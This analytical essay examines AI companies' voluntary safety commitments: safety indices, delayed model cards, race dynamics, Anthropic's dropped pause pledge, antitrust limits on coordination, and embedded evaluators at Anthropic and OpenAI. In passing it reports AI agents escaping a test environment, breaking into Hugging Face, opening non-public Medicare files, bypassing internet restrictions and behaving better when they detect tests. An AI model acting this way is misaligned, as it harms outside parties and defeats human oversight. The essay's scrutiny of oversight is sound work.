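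Some of that drop may come from changes to the index. The institute added a panel member and two indicators, one on the military use of AI and one on how companies respond to serious incidents. But it kept the same number of indicators for risk assessment, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all fell from the D range to an F in that category. Meta was the only one of the eight companies whose overall score rose.

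Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The grades alone can't prove this, because the index measures more than whether companies keep their promises. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, although none of the companies had promised a government that it would do so.

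Missing information makes the index hard to interpret, as it does Wang and colleagues' study. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims, and that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses very little. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. The four that didn't, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, took four of the five lowest places. They may be less careful than the others, or they may have lost marks they could have earned by answering.

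The table puts the three sets of scores together. A dash means that the researchers didn't assess the company.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety practice, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
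| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| Apple | 13% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | – | No framework | D- |
| Alibaba | – | – | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F |
| Mistral | – | No framework | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three studies, which is fairly good evidence that they do more than their competitors, or at least document more. The rankings differ for the companies below them. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute puts it well behind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit promises, for example about working out how a model might cause a catastrophe, while Google's uses phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Google does better when researchers also count its safety research and its reports on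 individual models.

xAI is a more worrying case. SaferAI gave it the second-highest score for working out how its models might cause harm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing models. If both are right, xAI described the dangers quite well on paper but had no clear way of acting on them.

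The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only disclosure. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about building a model, the model itself and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition had new questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive.

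IBM ranked first for openness about its models in the 2025 edition, with a score of 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Yet IBM is one of the companies that never published the full safety framework they promised at Seoul.

### Late and missing safety reports

Individual releases give a clearer test, because anyone can see whether a report came out with the model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card (another name for a system card). Google called this version experimental and published the card about three weeks later, when the public was already using the model.

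The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it wouldn't publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. The 2023 commitments partly supported this reasoning, since they covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. Google's excuse was weaker because the White House text made no exception for experimental versions that the public could use.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its own draft framework had promised to share the results of its tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card in August, about six weeks after the release.

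Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI's draft framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published the month after the model came out, so someone who read only that version wouldn't know Grok 4 had exceeded them.

Two of these reports eventually appeared, so the companies did not simply ignore their promises. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model. A hospital that began using Grok 4 on the day of its release would have waited six weeks for xAI's test results.

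### The Medicare files

Companies have also promised to share information about dangers with governments, but this can be slow to happen. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI took at least a month to find out what its agent had done, and a promise to report incidents doesn't help while the company doesn't know about them. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

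Even ten days is more than three times the 72 hours that New York's RAISE Act will allow from January 2027. If OpenAI learned of the incident before 26 August, it also took longer than the 15 days California's SB 53 allows. Neither law required OpenAI to tell Australia, and SB 53 might not have counted this as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. But the deadlines show how quickly legislators think a company can reasonably report an incident.

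A company can reasonably take some time to report, because it has to establish which files an agent opened and a hasty report could be wrong. It could still send a short warning first and the details later, so that the people responsible for the files can fix the security gap and check for other intruders.

OpenAI did not clearly break a promise. In 2023 it agreed to "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments, but the text gave no deadline. The Paris Call, which OpenAI signed two months after it notified the Australian government, calls for prompt notice of serious incidents but sets no deadline in days. On 9 September, the day before it notified Australia, OpenAI urged Congress to make incident reporting mandatory.

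Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for sharing information. OpenAI earned the mark for sharing with governments by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models. The score therefore showed that OpenAI had a channel to one government, but not how quickly it would tell another government that something had gone wrong.

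## Whether promises survive competition

A company can publish a safety report without delaying its next model, but if it holds a model back for three months of extra tests, it could permanently lose customers to a rival. If the rival will release its own model anyway, the company may decide that keeping its promise would hurt its business without making anyone much safer.

### Two developers and a penalty

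Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or fast. A careful developer finishes its safety tests before releasing a model, and a fast one skips some of them. The table gives invented profits, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A is fast** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 6 by being careful and 8 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 2 by being careful and 4 by being fast. A therefore earns 2 more by being fast whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both go fast and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

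Promising to be careful doesn't change these numbers if there is no penalty for breaking the promise. But if a company expects to lose more than 2 by breaking it, being careful becomes the better choice. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so a fine of 5 works only if someone catches more than 40 per cent of breaches. If inspectors catch 30 per cent, the expected fine is 1.5, and a company still gains 0.5 by breaking its promise. Losing customers or good researchers could have the same effect as a fine.

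Companies also release models repeatedly, which gives them another reason to be careful. If B responds to A's first breach by going fast from then on, A gains 2 today but earns 4 instead of 6 in every later round. A then does better by being careful, even without a fine, provided that B can see what A did and each round has a better than even chance of leading to another.

If a company thinks one release could settle the race, it has less reason to worry about how its rivals will respond next year to a broken promise. Some AI executives expect models to speed up the development of their successors, so that a small lead soon becomes a large one.

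### A third developer outside the agreement

A third developer, C, now enters the market. It has signed nothing and always goes fast, as DeepSeek or Alibaba could. C takes some customers from a fast competitor, which lowers that competitor's payoff by 1, and more from a careful competitor, whose models arrive later. The table shows how the agreement between A and B changes as C becomes a stronger competitor.

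| What C costs a careful developer | A and B each earn if both are careful | A and B each earn if both are fast | Gain from breaking the promise | Breaches someone must catch if the fine is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No third developer | 6 | 4 | 2 | More than 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | More than 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | More than 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | No rate is high enough |

When C reduces a careful developer's earnings by 3, A and B no longer gain anything from their agreement. When the reduction is 4, both would earn more by ending it. A bigger fine wouldn't help then, because the scheme is voluntary and they can leave.

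A and B might keep their promises for years while the outsider, C, has models too poor to attract their customers. But the industry's lowest safety standard would still be C's.

### What a formal model adds

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this race in more detail. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main examples. But an unsafe developer risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

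The outcome depends on whether the probability of disaster is above or below two thresholds, 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the unsafe developer's speed. At a speed of 1.5, these are about 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety out of self-interest. Below 33 per cent, they all earn more by taking the risk. Between the two, they would earn more if everyone were safe, but competition pushes them to be unsafe.

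Han and colleagues then let the developers make pledges:

1. Before racing, each developer decides whether to pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both agree.
2. If a developer breaks its pledge, either its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. A rival that does this also loses some speed.
3. Nobody can punish a developer that refused to pledge.
4. Developers tend to copy others that earn more, so successful strategies spread through a population of 100.

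When the risk was in the middle range, pledges backed by punishment made unsafe behaviour less common. The most successful developers were usually those that pledged, kept their word to others that pledged, and punished cheats. When the risk was low, developers refused to pledge and earned more by taking the risk. A rule punishing all unsafe behaviour would have prevented this, and such a rule is the over-regulation that the paper's title refers to.

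The pledges worked best when punishment hurt the cheat much more than the developer imposing it. When it slowed both equally, some cheats survived. The punishments were also severe, cutting a cheat's speed in the main examples from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. When an institution imposed only half that penalty, pledges did less to reduce unsafe behaviour. No AI company faces a comparable penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and real companies can't count on noticing every breach, whereas developers in the model can.

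The model also understates the problem of developers that refuse to pledge. In the model, a developer that is willing to pledge goes fast when it meets one that refuses, so the refuser gets no advantage. A real company can't easily set its speed separately for each rival. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and DeepSeek at the same time, and it can't test a model carefully when competing with one and skip the tests when competing with the other. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more players but leave pledges among larger groups to future work.

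Another limit of the model is that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, which is why taking a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as the best outcome for everyone. If the disaster were an engineered pathogen, most of the victims would be outside the industry, and the model doesn't count their losses. Its results are therefore more useful for thinking about penalties than for deciding how much risk to accept.

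### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the clearest example of competition weakening a promise. When Anthropic published it in September 2023, the company said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

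Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first was that the policy's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

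The company also said the political climate had turned against regulation. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but this had mostly not happened.

Some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later were too difficult for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

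If Anthropic couldn't protect a very dangerous model, a pause might have lasted a long time, but the company could still have decided not to build the model. The case for dropping the promise to pause depends on the claim that the world would be less safe if Anthropic fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains the company's view that less responsible developers could then take the lead and that Anthropic could lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for a company, and its competitors could say the same about themselves.

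Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and note that it was in a footnote.

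Anthropic's old policy set strong future safeguards that the company could weaken if its rivals did less. The new policy sets a lower starting level, and Anthropic will adopt the stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards when the cost is similar.

When companies copy each other, the outcome depends heavily on where they start. In the two-developer game, if A and B each repeat the other's last move, they stay careful if both started careful and stay fast if both started fast. Anthropic starts with some safeguards in place, because it kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but no company has to move first on the safeguards Anthropic postponed.

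Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund also reacted rather negatively at first. They worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that companies that had based their frameworks on its policy would weaken theirs too. They also thought that if Anthropic believed only collective action could solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

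They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also argue that the old policy gave managers a reason to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would have meant an expensive pause.

In place of the promise, Anthropic agreed to publish a list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only its own staff use. They also explain why the company decided to go ahead despite the risks, which Williams and Freund say no other frontier company did in a structured way. But the goals are not binding, and outsiders review the reports only in certain circumstances. Anthropic could now say in a report that the industry's risks were unacceptably high and still release the model.

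### Promises that depend on competitors

Like Anthropic, other companies made their safeguards depend on what their competitors did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, make the adjustment public, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said more loosely in its framework that year that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

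Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the most serious thresholds only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. A Meta model might therefore not reach them if a rival had already released a model that could do the same thing.

If anyone can already download a model that gives good instructions for making a weapon, blocking the same instructions in another model may achieve little. But a second dangerous model can still increase the risk if it is cheaper, easier to use or better at helping with the next step.

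These clauses also allow one careless company to weaken everyone else's promises. If a developer that has signed nothing releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI might relax its requirements, which could give Google DeepMind a reason to relax its own. Neither would have broken its framework. OpenAI would have to tell the public, so outsiders could at least see the change, but Google's looser wording left them with less to check.

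### The restraint of 2026

Later in 2026, AI companies did slow down in ways that probably cost them money. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. They were among about 1,200 that had escaped from a test environment. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and stopped some work on its next model, Astra. The training pause lasted two weeks.

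In late September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that should have had no internet connection. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

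Voluntary promises probably don't deserve most of the credit for this. The training pauses followed incidents, and Anthropic paused some of its training six months after removing its promise to pause, so it evidently didn't need the promise to do so.

OpenAI's framework probably had more influence on its decisions about Astra. In early August, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the framework's "critical" level for cyber risk. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Without a framework, it would have had no agreed level of risk at which to pause. But this happened only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so even here it is hard to tell how much the pause was due to the framework and how much to alarm over the attack.

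The government was also putting pressure on companies. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners and used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. In July members of Congress introduced bills on testing models before release and on requiring developers to be able to shut them down. A company that carried on after a serious incident could reasonably expect harsher government action.

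In the two-developer game, an incident can make caution the better choice for a company even without a promise. Suppose another break-in would lower a company's payoff by 10, while going fast would raise it by 2. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of a break-in is above 20 per cent. A company that had put the chance at 5 per cent might raise its estimate to 30 after watching its agents attack a stranger, then lower it again after a quiet year. A promise is supposed to keep the company careful during the quiet year too, and the pauses of 2026 are little evidence of whether one would.

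In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They wanted governments to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing a three-step plan. First, companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access to their systems, much like an employee's. Next, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. For example, if a model could break into computer systems at a certain success rate, it would need to pass agreed safety checks before its developer went further. The last step would bring in other countries, including undemocratic ones, with inspections to check that everyone complied.

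Anthropic committed to the first step by itself, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can let evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, but it needs their agreement to set joint limits. It also can't do much about developers abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". If Chinese companies see the limits as a way to keep them behind, they have little reason to join.

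### What competitors may agree on

Joint limits also raise a legal problem, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and pure limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

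The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies might have better evidence of danger than the engineers did, but they would face a similar objection.

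The law also hinders the punishments that make pledges work in Han and colleagues' model. If three laboratories agreed to cut off a fourth for training a model too quickly, the fourth could complain of an illegal boycott. A government agency that imposed the same penalty under a statute would mostly avoid this problem, which is one reason to prefer a law to a private agreement.

The table gives a rough guide to the risk of different kinds of cooperation. It draws on Holland & Knight and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

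| What competitors do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and security flaws | Low, if they leave out prices, output, customers and business plans |
| Pay for joint safety research while each sets its own release dates | Fairly low |
| Agree on tests that every model must pass before release | Uncertain, especially if the tests keep out rivals |
| Agree to limit computing power, slow training or delay releases | High |

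Companies that want to share threat information can look to a 2014 cybersecurity statement from the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of this information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement doesn't settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, mostly works at this safer end. Since it was founded in 2023, its members have funded safety research and developed common testing practices. In 2025 they also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If OpenAI discovered a new way to get past a model's safeguards, it could warn Anthropic before criminals tried it on Claude. This cooperation helps companies that already want to be careful, but the Forum can't fine a member or make it delay releasing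 a model.

Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* says the three companies are reportedly working on a standards body for the industry. Common standards would make it easier to see which companies fall short. But *The "Safety" Cartel*, a post by the blog aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when its competitors can release their models.

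### The lawsuits and the exemption

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Crowell & Moring mention more than one such suit.

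The plaintiffs rely partly on the public replies to Amodei's essay. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs will have to show that these replies amounted to an agreement, and praising an essay falls well short of accepting a limit on training. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

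Amodei had anticipated this difficulty, writing that the government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The request may have broadened since then. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

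OpenAI took a different position in public. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes that those talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing development. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they were talking about different kinds of agreement.

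Regulators have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and an exemption. But a company that wants its competitors to slow down too could sincerely want either one, since both would address the problem in the two-developer game. Ferguson's warning that the large laboratories want protection from competitors is harder to dismiss. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, rejected the idea of an exemption, saying "No to them colluding any further" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

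Guidance from the antitrust agencies might be enough for many kinds of cooperation. Most of the specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to say more clearly what companies may do. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The head of its antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with concerns. A favourable letter would reassure companies about the department, but their customers could still sue.

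Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited antitrust exemption for companies that share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the effort to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. Under the proposal as reported, Anthropic could warn OpenAI that a new training method had produced a model that tried to escape, but the two companies would still have no clear permission to agree not to use the method.

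## Whether outsiders can check what companies say

A penalty for breaking a promise works only if someone notices the breach, and the public can't see most of the work that AI companies promise to do. Outsiders can run an *evaluation*, which tests a company's models, or an *audit*, which checks whether its safety controls exist and work, and a company can pass one but fail the other.

Suppose a company uses AI agents to write software and claims that a monitoring system alerts an engineer whenever an agent misbehaves. An evaluator gives an agent 1,000 tasks and sees no misbehaviour, so the company passes the evaluation. An auditor then finds that the alerts go to an engineer who left the company in March. The company fails the audit because nobody would have known if an agent had misbehaved.

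A second company passes the audit because its engineers answer every alert within minutes and keep careful records. But its model is still dangerous. When the evaluator gives the company's agent the same 1,000 tasks, the agent tries to break into other people's computers in 50 of them.

The White House Accord describes an audit but lets companies use "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could read "or evaluator" as permission to hire an organisation that mostly tests models.

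### What evaluators can learn from a test

Evaluators are fairly open about the limits of their tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to get results that apply much beyond the test setting. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* also quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, who says evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A chatbot only answers questions, but an agent may use dozens of tools and deal with other agents, each of which can change what it does.

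Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. If he is right, a model could get a perfect score because it is safe or because it detected the test.

Mallen and his colleagues at other organizations think testing has some value. He sees fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing a goal far beyond that task. Conrad Stosz, of the non-profit evaluator Transluce, considers test results among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

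Short deadlines weaken outside evaluations. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four, after reducing the scope of its work. According to the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

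*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access to models and limited information about them. Europe's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

Evaluators accept these conditions because they depend on the company for access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms to them". An evaluator that refuses a four-day testing period can't test the model before its release, and the company can ask a less demanding evaluator instead.

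Companies have good reasons to be careful about which outsiders they give access to. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole METR's key for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator with deep access to several companies would be a very attractive target.

Tests can also endanger people outside the company. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exceeded the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners. Outside evaluators therefore need good controls of their own, as UK AISI also found in July.

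### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Evaluators' access used to be quite informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement by METR that it had tried out some procedures with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal arrangements with them. In September 2026, both companies promised to give evaluators employee-like access, which is much more ambitious. Evaluators with this access are called *embedded evaluators*.

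Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, talk to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. This role combines an evaluator's job with an auditor's. Anthropic also admits that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 18 September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

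Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. If its evaluators found Claude too dangerous to sell to banks, they would make their own colleagues' work harder. NPR reports that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators not to be owned or governed by a frontier company, not to have other significant business with one, and not to accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's other work with Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with the second condition.

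On 15 October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

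These terms came out of a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations, according to a person familiar with them.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get much less access than METR, which is in the top of three tiers the company is setting up. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier gets more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

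METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that it accepts free access to their models. METR has acknowledged that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some of its employees have close personal relationships with people at those companies. David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

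Ties like these would be hard to avoid altogether. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety in the nuclear industry and for the British government's AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had some contact with the companies. Disclosing the ties at least lets readers take them into account.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can't end the arrangement. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will have far more documents than they can read (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

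Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff, in a project that began before the embedded scheme. In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders could not have established this without such deep access.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what had caused the speedup would help others go faster too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers who previously had to trust Anthropic now have to trust METR. This is an improvement because METR is clearly more independent than Anthropic.

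### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but the terms were much narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised.

Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

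Apollo and Transluce also have different publication terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, but OpenAI refused to confirm it and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had refused and how this limited its conclusions. Transluce can't publish its results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

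OpenAI also approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could see the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). An ordinary employee would find it very hard to work without them.

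OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI described the scope of METR's work as narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Zvi writes that the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to outsiders. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, described Altman's promise as "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

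Zvi still considers the four organisations good choices and the work valuable. His main objection is that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will mostly evaluate models and tests, and do some work on whether particular safeguards would detect misbehaviour. An audit of the company's promises would have to cover much more.

### The Accord's auditors

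OpenAI has nevertheless said that these assessments "support our commitments" under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the Accord, OpenAI could count narrow studies of its models as its outside assessment, while another company could hire accountants to examine all its controls.

Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, an American firm that assesses companies' security. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains, as the National Law Review does, that the Accord doesn't define its auditors, and adds that it doesn't say how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that assesses controls it helped a company design is partly judging its own work. If the company keeps its biggest risks out of the assessment, customers may mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

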